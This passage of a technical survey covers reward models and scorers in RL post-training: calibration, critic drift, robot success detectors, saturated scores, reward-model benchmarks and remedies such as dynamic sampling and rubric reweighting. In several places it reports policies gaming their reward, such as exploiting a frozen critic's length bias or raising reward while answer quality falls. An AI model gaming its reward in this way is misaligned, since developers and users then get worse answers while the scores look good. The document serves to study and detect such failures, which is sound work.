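In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) also found that process reward models overestimate success. Their correction learns the whole distribution of likely success probabilities from the hidden state. It substantially improved calibration for process reward models whose rankings were already reliable, which suggests that even methods that use the hidden state depend on the model having learned something useful.

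### When the policy changes

One cause of overconfidence is that the policy used to train a process reward model may be better than the one that later relies on it. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts:

prediction − new policy's success rate = (prediction − old policy's success rate) + (old policy's success rate − new policy's success rate)

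If a strong policy completes 90% of some partial solutions and a weak one completes 50%, a value model that predicts the strong policy's rate exactly will overestimate the weak one's by 0.4. Qiao and colleagues tested this with problems that combine images and mathematics. On familiar kinds of problem with the original policy, the errors centred on zero. When a 2-billion-parameter model finished the solutions instead, the predictions were too high on average, especially on unfamiliar problems.

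Their remedy combines several predictions and gives more weight to the lower ones. With an illustrative setting, it would combine predictions of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6 into 0.69, while their plain average is 0.82. Three predictions of 0.82 would still combine to 0.82. The method can therefore separate two partial solutions with the same average score if the predictors disagree about one of them, but it can't help when every predictor gives every partial solution 0.97.

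The same mismatch can develop during training. If the critic stays fixed while the policy changes, it will tend to predict too little success when the policy improves and too much when it gets worse. A fixed cut-off between passing and failing answers could then misclassify some of them, even if the critic still ranked them correctly.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) took a critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematical reasoning, froze it, and continued training the policy with the critic's score as the only reward. When used as a continuous reward, the score initially produced better results than ordinary PPO with verified answers, but the policy then lost the gain by exploiting the critic's length bias. Correcting the score for length and reducing it to pass or fail prevented this exploitation.

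Updating the value estimator during training can prevent drift. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) trained its estimator alongside the policy and, every 40 steps, compared its predictions with the success rates of eight new answers per prompt. The estimator's error and its correlation with those rates remained stable throughout training.

### Taking the highest of several noisy estimates

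Value estimates can also be too high because an algorithm selects the largest one. Q-learning, an older reinforcement learning method, estimates the value of every action in a state. It updates an action's estimate using the reward plus the highest estimated value among the next actions. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) credits Thrun and Schwartz with identifying the resulting bias in 1993.

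Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0.5, and each estimate is independently either 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Both estimates are right on average. But the higher of the two is 0.6 three times out of four, so it averages 0.55. With ten such actions, the highest estimate averages almost exactly 0.6. Q-learning uses this inflated value to train the estimates for earlier states, so they become too high as well.

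Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates. It chooses the action with one set and takes the value from the other. In the example, the second set's estimate averages 0.5 whichever action is chosen, so the bias disappears. If the actions differ in true value, the method sometimes chooses a worse one, so the result is slightly too low on average.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) adapted Double Q-learning to neural networks and showed that Q-learning's overestimation bias grows with the number of actions. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes that adaptation as only partly correcting the bias.

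The estimates in the two-action example are right on average for each action, but they aren't calibrated, because actions estimated at 0.6 are worth 0.5. A calibrated estimator with no better information would give both actions 0.5, and the maximum of its estimates would then be accurate. Its estimates would also give no reason to prefer one action over the other, which is correct here because the two are equally good.

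PPO's critic learns from the rewards given to sampled responses, so it doesn't take a maximum over actions. Best-of-n sampling picks the answer with the highest score, so noise can make that score too high even if scores are right on average before selection.

### Critics that start wrong or learn nothing

Developers often start a PPO critic from a copy of the reward model, which causes a different bias. As *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) explains, the reward model learned to score only complete responses, so it tends to give lower scores to earlier tokens, where the response is less complete. The critic's initial values are therefore too low near the beginning of a response. The advantages then depend on a token's position, and the policy learns to write shorter responses.

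The proposed fix is to train the critic before changing the policy. Developers sample responses from a fixed policy and train the critic on their rewards until its loss is low and its explained variance is satisfactory. Explained variance is the share of variation in rewards that the predictions account for. Unlike ECE, it detects a constant prediction, which explains none of the variation. *VAPO* (2025) uses the same fix and reports that without it, responses to long-reasoning tasks became much shorter and performance worsened.

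*Hista and Numca* (2026) compared critics' predictions with the average reward from repeated continuations of the same partial response. It found that PPO critics' predictions regularly degenerate to a simplistic baseline that gives the policy no useful guidance.

### Robots and failed attempts

Robotics developers use learned success detectors to judge whether a robot has completed a task, but many of the recordings available for training them show successes. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) creates examples of failure by pairing successful videos with the wrong instruction or cutting the videos short. Without such examples, a detector could fit its training data well by giving everything a high score.

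*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a model trained only on progress labels, which rise steadily from 0 to 1 during a successful demonstration. On unfamiliar robots and scenes, the model's predictions correlated at 0.93 with elapsed time in successful videos, but its final scores averaged only 0.08 higher for successes than for failures. Training it to compare attempts raised the gap to 0.24, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.32, while the correlation hardly changed. A model may be able to get a high correlation mainly by recognising how much of a video has passed.

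Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, tested Lee and colleagues' reward model on a real robot. It often gave the maximum reward for the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object. Training with this model raised the robot's success rate from 20% to 55%, while training with Robometer raised it to 85%. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

The broadest comparison, *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), tested 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector labels correctly, so a detector that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The best detector reached 77%. On assembly tasks, where success may depend on whether two parts touch, none exceeded 60%.

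In a set of 30 failed kitchen tasks, the best detector overall recognised 40% of the failures, and Lee and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model recognised none. These numbers are rough, since a repeat with slightly different settings raised the 40% to 57%. Navasardyan and colleagues also report that detectors generally lean towards judging a task successful when the evidence is ambiguous. In one case, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the detector's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. They base the claim of a general bias on informal inspection, mostly of one model.

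Some detectors err in the opposite direction. One had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test were failures. On a balanced set, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. It had looked accurate because it almost always predicted failure, which was the more common outcome in the published test.

Other results are much better. *TOPReward* (2026) scored attempts using the probabilities that a general vision-language model assigns to its possible answers. In a test with 279 attempts, a successful attempt scored higher than a failed one 96.5% of the time. This shows that the scores rank attempts well, but not whether the probabilities are correct. *RoboJev* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new recordings from SO-101, a low-cost robot arm, although the model it was built from ranked outcomes slightly better in one unfamiliar setting.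 In *FailBench*, all five specialised detectors did worse than the general models they were built from, though the difference was tiny for two of them.

Navasardyan and colleagues improved their best detector by cropping the video to the area that showed whether the attempt had worked. Cropping corrected 223 judgements and made 160 correct ones wrong, raising balanced accuracy from 77.3% to 79.7%. This modest gain came from making the relevant evidence easier to see, which adjusting the detector's scores could not have done.

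## How can one tell a saturated scorer from a batch of good answers?

If 95 of 100 answers get the top mark, either the policy has become good or the scorer no longer gives mistakes lower scores. The scores look the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes evidence from outside the scorer, such as labels from people who can't see the scores, and wrong answers added to the batch as a test.

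### What a ceiling does to an evaluation

Averages near the top of the scale hide differences between systems. Suppose a pass/fail scorer passes every good answer but also 90% of the bad ones. A system whose answers are good 90% of the time then averages 0.99, and one whose answers are good 60% of the time averages 0.96. If the scorer treats both systems alike,

gap in average score = (share of good answers passed − share of bad answers passed) × gap in true quality

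which here is 0.1 × 30 points, or 3 points. An evaluator would need about 15 times as many answers to detect this gap as to detect the true one with a perfect scorer.

A judge's scores can agree fairly well with reference labels overall but be much less useful for choosing among answers to the same prompt. In Landesberg's test with four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but much of that agreement came from differences between prompts. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. Picking the highest-scoring answer captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over a random choice. With two answers per prompt, comparing them directly raised the figure from 21% to 61%.

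When several answers tie for the top score, the choice among them has to be arbitrary. The best-of-n procedure in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) takes the tied answer that the policy generated first, which is no better than picking one at random.

Some measures of agreement hide this. Suppose one judge rejects the worst of five answers and accepts the other four. It orders four of the ten pairs correctly and ties the other six. A second judge ranks all five answers and gets eight pairs right and two wrong. On Kendall's τ-a, which is right pairs minus wrong pairs, divided by all pairs, the first judge scores 0.4 and the second 0.6. Kendall's τ-b uses a smaller denominator when there are ties, √(4 × 10) for the first judge, so the first judge scores 0.63 and the second still scores 0.6. τ-b therefore puts the first judge ahead, even though that judge has only a one-in-four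 chance of picking the best answer. Gondara and colleagues found the same reversal in their data, where τ-b ranked the accept/reject format best and τ-a ranked it last.

The training reward can mislead in the same way, as in the rubric experiments where it climbed while the answers got worse. It can also stay flat while the answers get worse. Verma's (2026) guide, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes a search agent whose reward gave partial credit for overlap with the right answer. The reward held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

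### Start with the scores

An evaluator first samples several new answers to each prompt from the current policy and measures the share that receive the maximum score. A Bradley-Terry reward model has no maximum, so the evaluator instead measures the share that score above a reference level. A high share calls for further checks, since good answers could also produce it.

The next thing to check is where the remaining spread lies:

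total variance = average variance within prompts + variance of the prompt averages

Suppose 25 prompts get four answers each, and 95 of the 100 answers score 1 while the other five score 0.6. If the five lower scores fall on five different prompts, 20 prompts have tied scores and 79% of the variance lies within prompts. If four of them fall on one prompt and the fifth on another, 24 prompts have tied scores and only 16% of the variance lies within prompts. The histogram of scores is identical in both cases, but in the second case GRPO and best-of-n can use score differences on only one prompt instead of five.

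Verma recommends logging the share of tied groups from the first training step onward, counting groups that are all right separately from groups that are all wrong. In *PAPO* (2026), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a pass/fail reward, the share of tied groups rose from about 40% to 69% as accuracy levelled off.

### Label the top-scored answers blind

To measure how often a top score is deserved, people or a checking program label a random sample of the top-scored answers without seeing the scores. Agreement between scores and labels across all answers is less informative, because a scorer can reach high agreement just by rejecting obvious failures.

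In the invented example below, the policy gives 100 answers, of which 95 score 1 and five score 0.6. The evaluator also writes 40 wrong answers and has the scorer grade them.

| | Good policy, working scorer | Good policy, blind scorer | Weak policy, blind scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with the top score | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Average score | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Good answers among the 95 | 92 | 88 | 57 |
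| Good answers among the other 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Planted wrong answers with the top score | 8 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Labeling a small sample of the top-scored answers is enough to identify the weak policy. With the working scorer, only three of the 95 top-scored answers are bad, so a random sample of 20 always has at least 17 good ones. With the weak policy, fewer than 1% of such samples would have that many. The weak policy's low-scored answers are also 60% good, so the score doesn't help distinguish good answers from bad ones.

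The same labels can't reliably show whether a good policy has a working scorer, because each of the two good policies gave only seven bad answers to test the scorer on. Both gave 93 good answers in total, and 92 out of 95 is hard to distinguish from 88 out of 95.

Rare harms are also easy to miss. If one answer in 100 is harmful, a sample of 20 labeled answers has an 82% chance of including none. It takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

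### Plant mistakes and measure separation

A good policy makes too few mistakes to test its scorer, so the evaluator has to supply some. The simplest way is to spoil good answers, for instance by changing a dose or removing a warning. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) told language models to make subtle factual errors in some of their answers. One wrong answer in the resulting test falsely claims that Test cricket awards a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes.

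The test answers should also vary in polish. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes RM-Bench, which combines injected errors with answers restyled to look more polished, so a reward model does well only if it rewards substance over style.

The usual summary of such a test is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The curve plots the share of good answers that score above a cut-off against the share of bad answers that do, for every cut-off. The area under it equals the chance that a random good answer outscores a random bad one, with ties counting half. A scorer that ranks every good answer above every bad one gets 1, and one that gives every answer the same score gets 0.5.

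For the working scorer in the example, about 99% of the policy's good answers get the top mark, compared with 20% of the planted ones. A good answer outscores a planted one 79% of the time and ties with it 21% of the time, so the area is 0.79 + 0.21/2 ≈ 0.89. The evaluator should calculate the area separately for wrong and for harmful answers. A scorer that catches every arithmetic slip may still give top marks to dangerous advice, and a single figure for both kinds could hide that.

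Planted mistakes probably make the scorer look better than it is. Training removes the mistakes the scorer catches, so the mistakes left in the policy's answers tend to be ones the scorer misses. In the example, the working scorer gives the top mark to 20% of the answers with planted mistakes, but to three of the policy's own seven bad answers.

Asking a judge model how sure it is doesn't replace this test. *VERA* (2026) measured how well an 8-billion-parameter judge's confidence separated its correct verdicts from its mistakes. When the judge stated its confidence in words, the area under the curve averaged 0.53 over five test sets, barely above chance. Confidence taken from its output probabilities reached 0.69.

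### Score the same answers again

Small differences between scores may be noise. Girrbach and colleagues found that a judge's marks for an answer shift from run to run, so the evaluator should have the judge score some answers several times. If the noise is independent of quality,

variance within a prompt = variance from real differences + variance between repeated scores of one answer

Suppose the scores of different answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.02, and repeated scores of a single answer have a standard deviation of 0.017. Then noise accounts for about 72% of the variance, and GRPO would mostly be amplifying noise.

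A reward model that outputs a number directly normally gives an answer the same score every time, so scoring it again adds no information. Rewording the answer without changing its meaning is a better test, since the score shouldn't move much. Stable scores can still be wrong, because a scorer that gives everything the top mark is also perfectly stable.

### Why the answers must come from the current policy

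A scorer can pass all these tests on old answers and fail on new ones. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models and ten policies of increasing quality on questions from StackExchange, then trained each policy against each reward model. Better reward models produced better final policies up to a point, after which improving the reward model further made no difference. The paper calls this plateau in policy quality "saturation", which is a different sense of the word from scores near a ceiling.

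To find out why, the researchers had two of their policies answer each of 1,000 instructions. People chose the better answer without knowing which policy wrote it, and the best reward model scored both. Its scores conflicted with people's choices 35% of the time according to the paper's abstract, and about 40% according to the section describing the experiment. The same reward model could distinguish good from bad reference answers to those instructions, so the problem was with scoring the policies' own answers. Larger base models didn't help. Scores matched people's choices between 60% and 61% of the time with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, where chance would give 50%.

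Some of the mismatch may come from pairs on which people disagree with each other. For comparison, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *RMB* that GPT-4's preferences matched people's on about 75% of the helpfulness pairs. But removing the instructions on which the reward model and people disagreed significantly improved the trained policy, which suggests that the errors were harmful. Automatically filtering out 20% of the instructions in a similar way also helped, while discarding a random 20% did not.

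Scorers that developers keep updating need the same repeated checks. In the *VERA* experiments, an 8-billion-parameter judge chose the right answer on only 49.6% of held-out safety questions after several rounds of updates. A short repair with 900 randomly chosen comparisons brought its accuracy back to 80.6%, and comparisons targeting likely errors brought it to 86.9%. *VERA* traces the failure to questions where the right answer was a refusal.

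### What reward-model benchmarks measure

Developers mostly choose reward models by their benchmark results, and the standard metric is pairwise accuracy, which ignores how far apart a reward model's scores are. The answers in the benchmark also usually come from a collection of other models, not from the policy the developer wants to train. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among top reward models, results on the original RewardBench had come to correlate negatively with the quality of the policies trained with those models.

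Ranking a good answer above several worse ones is a stricter test of a scorer than ranking it above just one. Zhou and colleagues tested models both ways. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in 2024, got 76.4% of the harmlessness pairs right but ranked the winner above every loser in only 51.8% of the lists. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 66.1% to 29.9%. Part of the drop occurs because a longer list offers more chances to fail, but best-of-n selection has the same problem.

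RewardBench 2 pairs each prompt with one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users, and answers from 20 models. Leading reward models score 20 or more points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

Its "Ties" section bears most directly on saturation. Each question, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", has many right answers. A scorer does well if it puts every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored right answers. A scorer that gives every answer the top mark fails. But a scorer that shrinks all its gaps by the same factor would still pass, because the test only compares the gaps with each other.

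| Scorer | Average | Safety | Ties | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8 billion) | 84.1 | 96.7 | 81.2 | 66.3 |
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5, 72 billion) | 82.1 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 89.5 | 83.7 | 41.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.4 | 90.3 | 67.2 | 54.4 |

Malik and colleagues reported these scores before developers released much stronger general models. In those results, the 21 leading scorers range only from 88% to 97% on safety, but from 67% to 91% on Ties.

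The high safety scores deserve some caution. In each safety item, three answers comply with the request and the fourth, which is correct, doesn't. A scorer that favoured all refusals would therefore do well. The test also does little to measure how scorers rate answers that are harmful because of bad advice, like answer E in the burn example. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six safety items as mislabelled or debatable, including one that marks a refusal to write a Game of Thrones script as correct. Six items out of 450 account for 1.3 points, which matters when the best scorers are 3 points from the ceiling.

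Some recent work drops features that make the benchmark harder. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each item back into three pairs. A scorer that gets each pair right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get all three right on only 73% of items. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties because that subset doesn't fit a setup in which the judge picks one best answer.

Benchmark scores predict a reward model's usefulness better when it picks the best of several answers than when it is used for PPO training. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on seven tasks, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. They also used PPO to train policies against 17 reward models. Those scoring from about 50 to 68 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies, but some of the highest scorers produced clearly worse ones because they came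 from a different base model than the policy or had learned from a different mix of prompts. A good benchmark score can rule out a bad scorer, but it can't replace tests on the policy's own answers.

### Finished run or failed scorer?

A reward curve flattens both when the policy has learned all it can from the task and when the training signal has disappeared. Verma gives an example of the first case. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 81.7% to 93.0% in 50 steps and 94.6% in 100, then reached only 94.9% by step 250. The model had learned nearly all it could from the task, and Verma concludes that the run should have stopped earlier.

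In a run on hard competition problems, about 70% of the steps had zero reward and zero loss because every attempt in them had failed. Verma drafted an order to stop the run, then noticed that the other steps had an average reward of 0.48 and that the model was still learning.

Verma's guide therefore reads the reward together with the share of tied groups and the accuracy on held-out questions.

| Training reward | Tied groups | Held-out accuracy | Verma's reading |
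|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Few or moderate | Not yet moving | Possible delay, so continue |
| Flat | Many | Flat | Dead signal, so change the data or reward |
| Flat | Many | Improving | Learning from the mixed groups, so continue |
| Rising | Any | Falling | Reward hacking, so stop and audit |

Patience matters for the first pattern, because the curves trailed the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps in these runs.

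The second pattern does not support that reading on its own. Under a pass/fail reward, a finished run also has many tied groups, because the policy solves most problems on every attempt. Counting all-right and all-wrong groups separately, as Verma advises elsewhere, resolves the ambiguity when a program checks the answers, as it did in these runs. With a learned scorer, "all right" only means that every answer got the top score.

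Deciding whether the run is finished then requires blind labels and planted mistakes. If the top-scored answers are good and the scorer catches the planted mistakes, the run is finished on those prompts. If the answers are good but the scorer misses the planted mistakes, the policy may be fine to use, but further training against that scorer is risky because the scorer would not penalise the policy for getting worse. If many top-scored answers are bad, the scorer has failed, even if the reward curve looks healthy.

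### Why a blunt scorer can still rank whole systems

A scorer that is nearly useless for choosing between two answers may still show which of two systems is better. Suppose system A always answers slightly better than system B. The scorer gives both answers the same score on 90% of prompts, and scores A's answer higher on 70% of the rest. On a single prompt, with ties broken at random, it picks the better answer 52% of the time. Over 1,000 prompts, it gives different scores to about 100 pairs and scores A's answer higher in about 70 of them, which would be very unlikely if the systems were equally good.

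Accuracy measured on a small set of prompts is imprecise. Verma calculates that an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of 16 points with 36 questions, 4.4 points with 500 and 3.1 points with 1,000. One checkpoint of the search agent scored 66.7% on a small set of trivia questions and 55.6% on a set of 500.

Averaging removes only random error. If the scorer favours long answers and one system writes longer ones, more prompts will make the wrong ranking look more certain. Malik and colleagues found a bias of this kind in reward models, which tend to rank the writing of their own base model higher than other reward models do. So if a developer compares a new policy with a rival's using a reward model built from the same base as the new policy, the new policy could win clearly and repeatedly when blind readers wouldn't confirm the result.

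## What can be done when every sampled answer gets the top score?

The right response depends on what kind of scorer gave the top scores. If a checking program has confirmed that every final answer is correct, the scores are accurate, and the only problem is that GRPO can't learn from a tie. If a learned scorer gave the scores, some of the answers may be bad, and a developer who treats the prompt as solved leaves them uncorrected. Most published remedies were developed for mathematics, where a program checks the answers, and not all of them work with learned scorers.

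### Skip the prompt and draw another

*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a method called dynamic sampling. It samples 16 answers to each prompt, discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps drawing new prompts until it has a full batch with mixed results. Without this filtering, the number of useful prompts per batch shrinks as the policy improves, and the gradient gets noisier.

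Adding dynamic sampling raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the system's changes. The researchers added it after all the others, so the result doesn't show how much dynamic sampling would help on its own.

Filtering out tied groups means sampling extra answers. If a share t of the groups are tied, filling a batch takes 1/(1 − t) times as many prompts, or 3.2 times as many at the 69% that *PAPO* reported when accuracy levelled off. *DAPO* argues that this need not slow training, because a system that waits for every answer to finish spends most of its time on a few very long ones. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) objects that published training curves usually count only the learning steps, when there can be five times as many sampling steps.

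The same paper calculates the cost of staying with one prompt until it has produced both a success and a failure. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the expected number of answers is

1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

which is 3 when p is 0.5, about 10 when p is 0.9 and 100 when p is 0.99. DAPO avoids the worst of this by moving on to other prompts, but it still needs a supply of prompts that the policy sometimes fails.

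Filtering also changes what the policy learns. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) shows that filtering multiplies the expected advantages of right and wrong answers by different factors. On prompts the policy rarely solves, the push away from wrong answers becomes much stronger, while the push towards the rare right ones hardly changes. By the same reasoning, on prompts the policy nearly always solves, the push towards right answers grows and the push away from the rare wrong ones hardly changes. If the policy solves a prompt 95% of the time, a right answer in a group of eight has only a 30% chance of having a wrong answer in its group, so filtering multiplies its expected advantage by about 3.3.

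*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling hindered further improvement after accuracy peaked around step 75. But it describes the filter as removing correct answers from within a group, which isn't what DAPO does, so this is weak evidence against DAPO's version.

Some methods use less compute on easy prompts. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples answers in stages and stops once one is correct. Single-stream Policy Optimization takes one answer per prompt and draws prompts with predictable outcomes less often. Yang and colleagues, whose method comes next, also list estimating a prompt's difficulty before sampling and replaying older groups that had mixed scores. These methods use past results to predict future ones, so a developer should occasionally retest the skipped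 prompts in case the policy can no longer solve them.

Harder problems would produce mixed scores again, but Yang and colleagues note that writing them often takes expert effort, reliable checking and careful control over the mix of problems.

With a learned scorer, skipping tied prompts can leave the scorer's mistakes uncorrected. If the policy answers the burn question with five polished versions of the harmful answer E and all five get top marks, the question drops out of training and the reward never discourages those answers.

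### Recycle the solved problems

Yang and colleagues tested whether a policy can still learn from problems it already solves. They intervened at four points in the training loop, using the same solved mathematics problems as in their ordinary GRPO runs.

They first changed the problems by rephrasing them or adding irrelevant information. They then changed the sampling, either by raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5, which makes word choices more random, or by including two deliberately wrong solutions in each group of eight. To get the wrong solutions, they told the policy to solve the problem as a student with one subtle, plausible misconception, follow it consistently without mentioning it, and finish with an incorrect answer.

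The third kind of change added a second score, weighted 0.5, to the pass/fail mark. This score came from a reward model or from a judge model that rated either the reasoning or how much a solution's approach differed from the others. The last change, zero padding, added imaginary scores of 0 to the calculation of the group's mean and standard deviation, without changing the answers or their rewards. Eight correct answers then all got the same positive advantage.

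| Training on solved problems | Average of eight benchmarks, 1.7 billion parameters | Average of eight benchmarks, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Irrelevant information | 28.1 | 39.3 |
| Rephrased problems | 27.4 | 37.4 |
| Higher temperature | 29.7 | 38.1 |
| Deliberately wrong solutions | 31.5 | 41.2 |
| Added reward-model score | 29.6 | 40.2 |
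| Added rating of the reasoning | 30.0 | 38.2 |
| Added rating of diversity | 28.0 | 35.1 |
| Zero padding, two zeros | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| Zero padding, three zeros | 30.7 | 35.9 |

Deliberately wrong solutions gave the best results for both models. For the smaller model, the researchers repeated the comparison with three random seeds, and the worst run with wrong solutions scored 31.5, compared with 29.7 for the best ordinary run. The other results come from single runs, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

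Fine-tuning on solutions by a stronger, 8-billion-parameter model left both averages slightly below those of the original models. An earlier method, which forces unusual continuations in some answers, reached 30.9 with the smaller model but only 36.8 with the larger one.

The larger model's gain over ordinary GRPO came from outside mathematics. Its overall result on the four mathematics tests barely changed, because a drop on the 2025 AIME cancelled small improvements on two others. Nearly half of the total gain came from the graduate-level science questions, where ordinary GRPO had lowered the score but the new method raised it to 40.4%. Much of the benefit therefore came from avoiding that drop. For the smaller model, mathematics accounts for a little over half of the gain.

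The method also helped when only 40% of the training problems were saturated, raising the average score from 38.0 to 39.8. On Llama 3.1, a model from a different family, the gain was smaller, from 25.0 to 25.6. In a preliminary run, Yang and colleagues checked every ten steps for newly solved problems and recycled those too. They had found 443 by step 80.

This depends on knowing that the added solutions are wrong and the others are right. With a learned scorer, a developer could add bad answers and score them 0 by hand, but the other six answers in the group would all get a positive advantage. If those six were versions of answer E, training would reinforce them.

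### Why a spread of scores is not enough

When two of the eight answers in a group are wrong, each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73, regardless of where the wrong answers came from. Yang and colleagues used this fact to test whether the content of the wrong answers matters.

| How they made the wrong answers | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
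| No wrong answers (ordinary GRPO) | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Correct solution with only the final answer changed | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Start of a solution, continued towards a chosen wrong answer | 30.3 | 37.3 |
| Whole solution based on a misconception | 31.5 | 41.2 |

Creating negative examples by changing only the final answer left both models worse than ordinary GRPO did. The larger model's score on the 2025 AIME fell to 4.0%, compared with 27.4% after ordinary GRPO. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so training pushed the policy away from the sound reasoning as well as the wrong number at the end. A solution that follows a misconception from the start is a better negative example because more of the penalized steps are wrong.

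Zero padding fails for a different reason. If a group has G correct answers and k added zeros, each correct answer gets the advantage

√( k(G + k − 1) / (G(G + k)) )

With eight answers, this is 0.47 for two zeros and 0.97 for eight zeros. Adding zeros strengthens the push, but the push is the same for every answer, so it doesn't show which solution is better. If the policy always solves the problem, equal pushes towards all sampled answers cancel out on average, because their probabilities can rise only if those of other correct answers fall. The policy then drifts randomly towards whichever solutions it happened to sample.

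The larger model did worse than ordinary GRPO with every amount of padding that Yang and colleagues tried, and its average fell to 32.4 with eight zeros. The smaller model improved with three zeros. It may have still failed some of the problems occasionally, so that reinforcing its correct solutions taught it something, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

### Shift weight to the criteria that still separate answers

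When the score comes from a rubric, tied scores usually begin as ties on individual criteria. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) had two models each answer 1,300 prompts several times before any rubric training. Between 17% and 26% of the criteria were met by every answer in the group, and another 20% to 33% were met by none. Criteria of either kind add the same amount to every answer's score. The weights people had assigned to the criteria were almost unrelated to how much the answers differed on them.

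POW3R multiplies each human-assigned weight by a factor that grows with the standard deviation of the verdicts on that criterion. The standard deviation is 0.5 if half the answers meet the criterion, 0.33 if seven of eight do, and 0 if all do. The factor stays within fixed bounds, so a criterion that every answer meets keeps some weight. Each category of criteria also keeps its share of the total weight. POW3R came first in 24 of 30 comparisons with other ways of combining the same criteria, and it reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps.

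*RuACT* (2026) points out a limit to reweighting a rubric's criteria. Suppose a rubric has two criteria with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. All four answers meet the first and two meet the second, so the scores are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.75. Swapping the weights changes the scores to 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.25, but the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 in both cases because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. New weights matter only if the answers differ on at least two criteria. When every answer meets every criterion, no choice of weights can break the tie.

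Other methods choose the weights differently. According to *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), DIVA ignores the human weights and uses the variance of the verdicts. *CompoWorld* (2026) gives more weight to criteria that answers often miss, and its smoothed evaluation score reached about 0.75 near step 110, compared with 0.70 without reweighting. *MetaRubric* (2026) also favours missed criteria but measures the failures in a separate grading pass. It pools criteria of the same severity because each prompt has its own criteria and a single criterion provides too little data.

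POW3R assumes that the criteria on which answers differ are worth learning from, which may be false if the policy is gaming them. POW3R was the reweighting method that did worse than no change at all in the rubric-dropout experiments by Yang, Guo and colleagues, whose paper shares an author, Tyagi, with the POW3R paper. When Tyagi and colleagues evaluated POW3R, they graded the final answers with a stronger model than the training judge, but they still used rubrics, so their evaluation could miss faults that the rubrics leave out.

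### Replace or split the criteria

New criteria can break a tie. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations. At each step, GPT-4.1 read the sampled reports and the existing rubric, then wrote new criteria. Some rewarded strengths the rubric had missed, and others penalised bad behaviour, such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score. The system then deleted the new criteria on which all reports scored the same. Of the rest, it kept a limited number whose scores varied most.

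A second set of criteria, written from search results before training, stayed in place throughout. Keeping them is useful because a criterion that every answer meets has no effect on training now, but will penalise any later answer that fails it.

Training with only the initial criteria lowered the average score by up to 2 points, and the gap widened over time. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of breaking ties, because the new criteria also included facts the model had found while searching.

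*RuACT* keeps a saturated criterion and adds up to three finer ones. A language model proposes candidates from the prompt and the original criterion, and the system selects ones that some answers meet and others don't. The new criteria share half of the original's weight, so the requirement as a whole counts no more than before.

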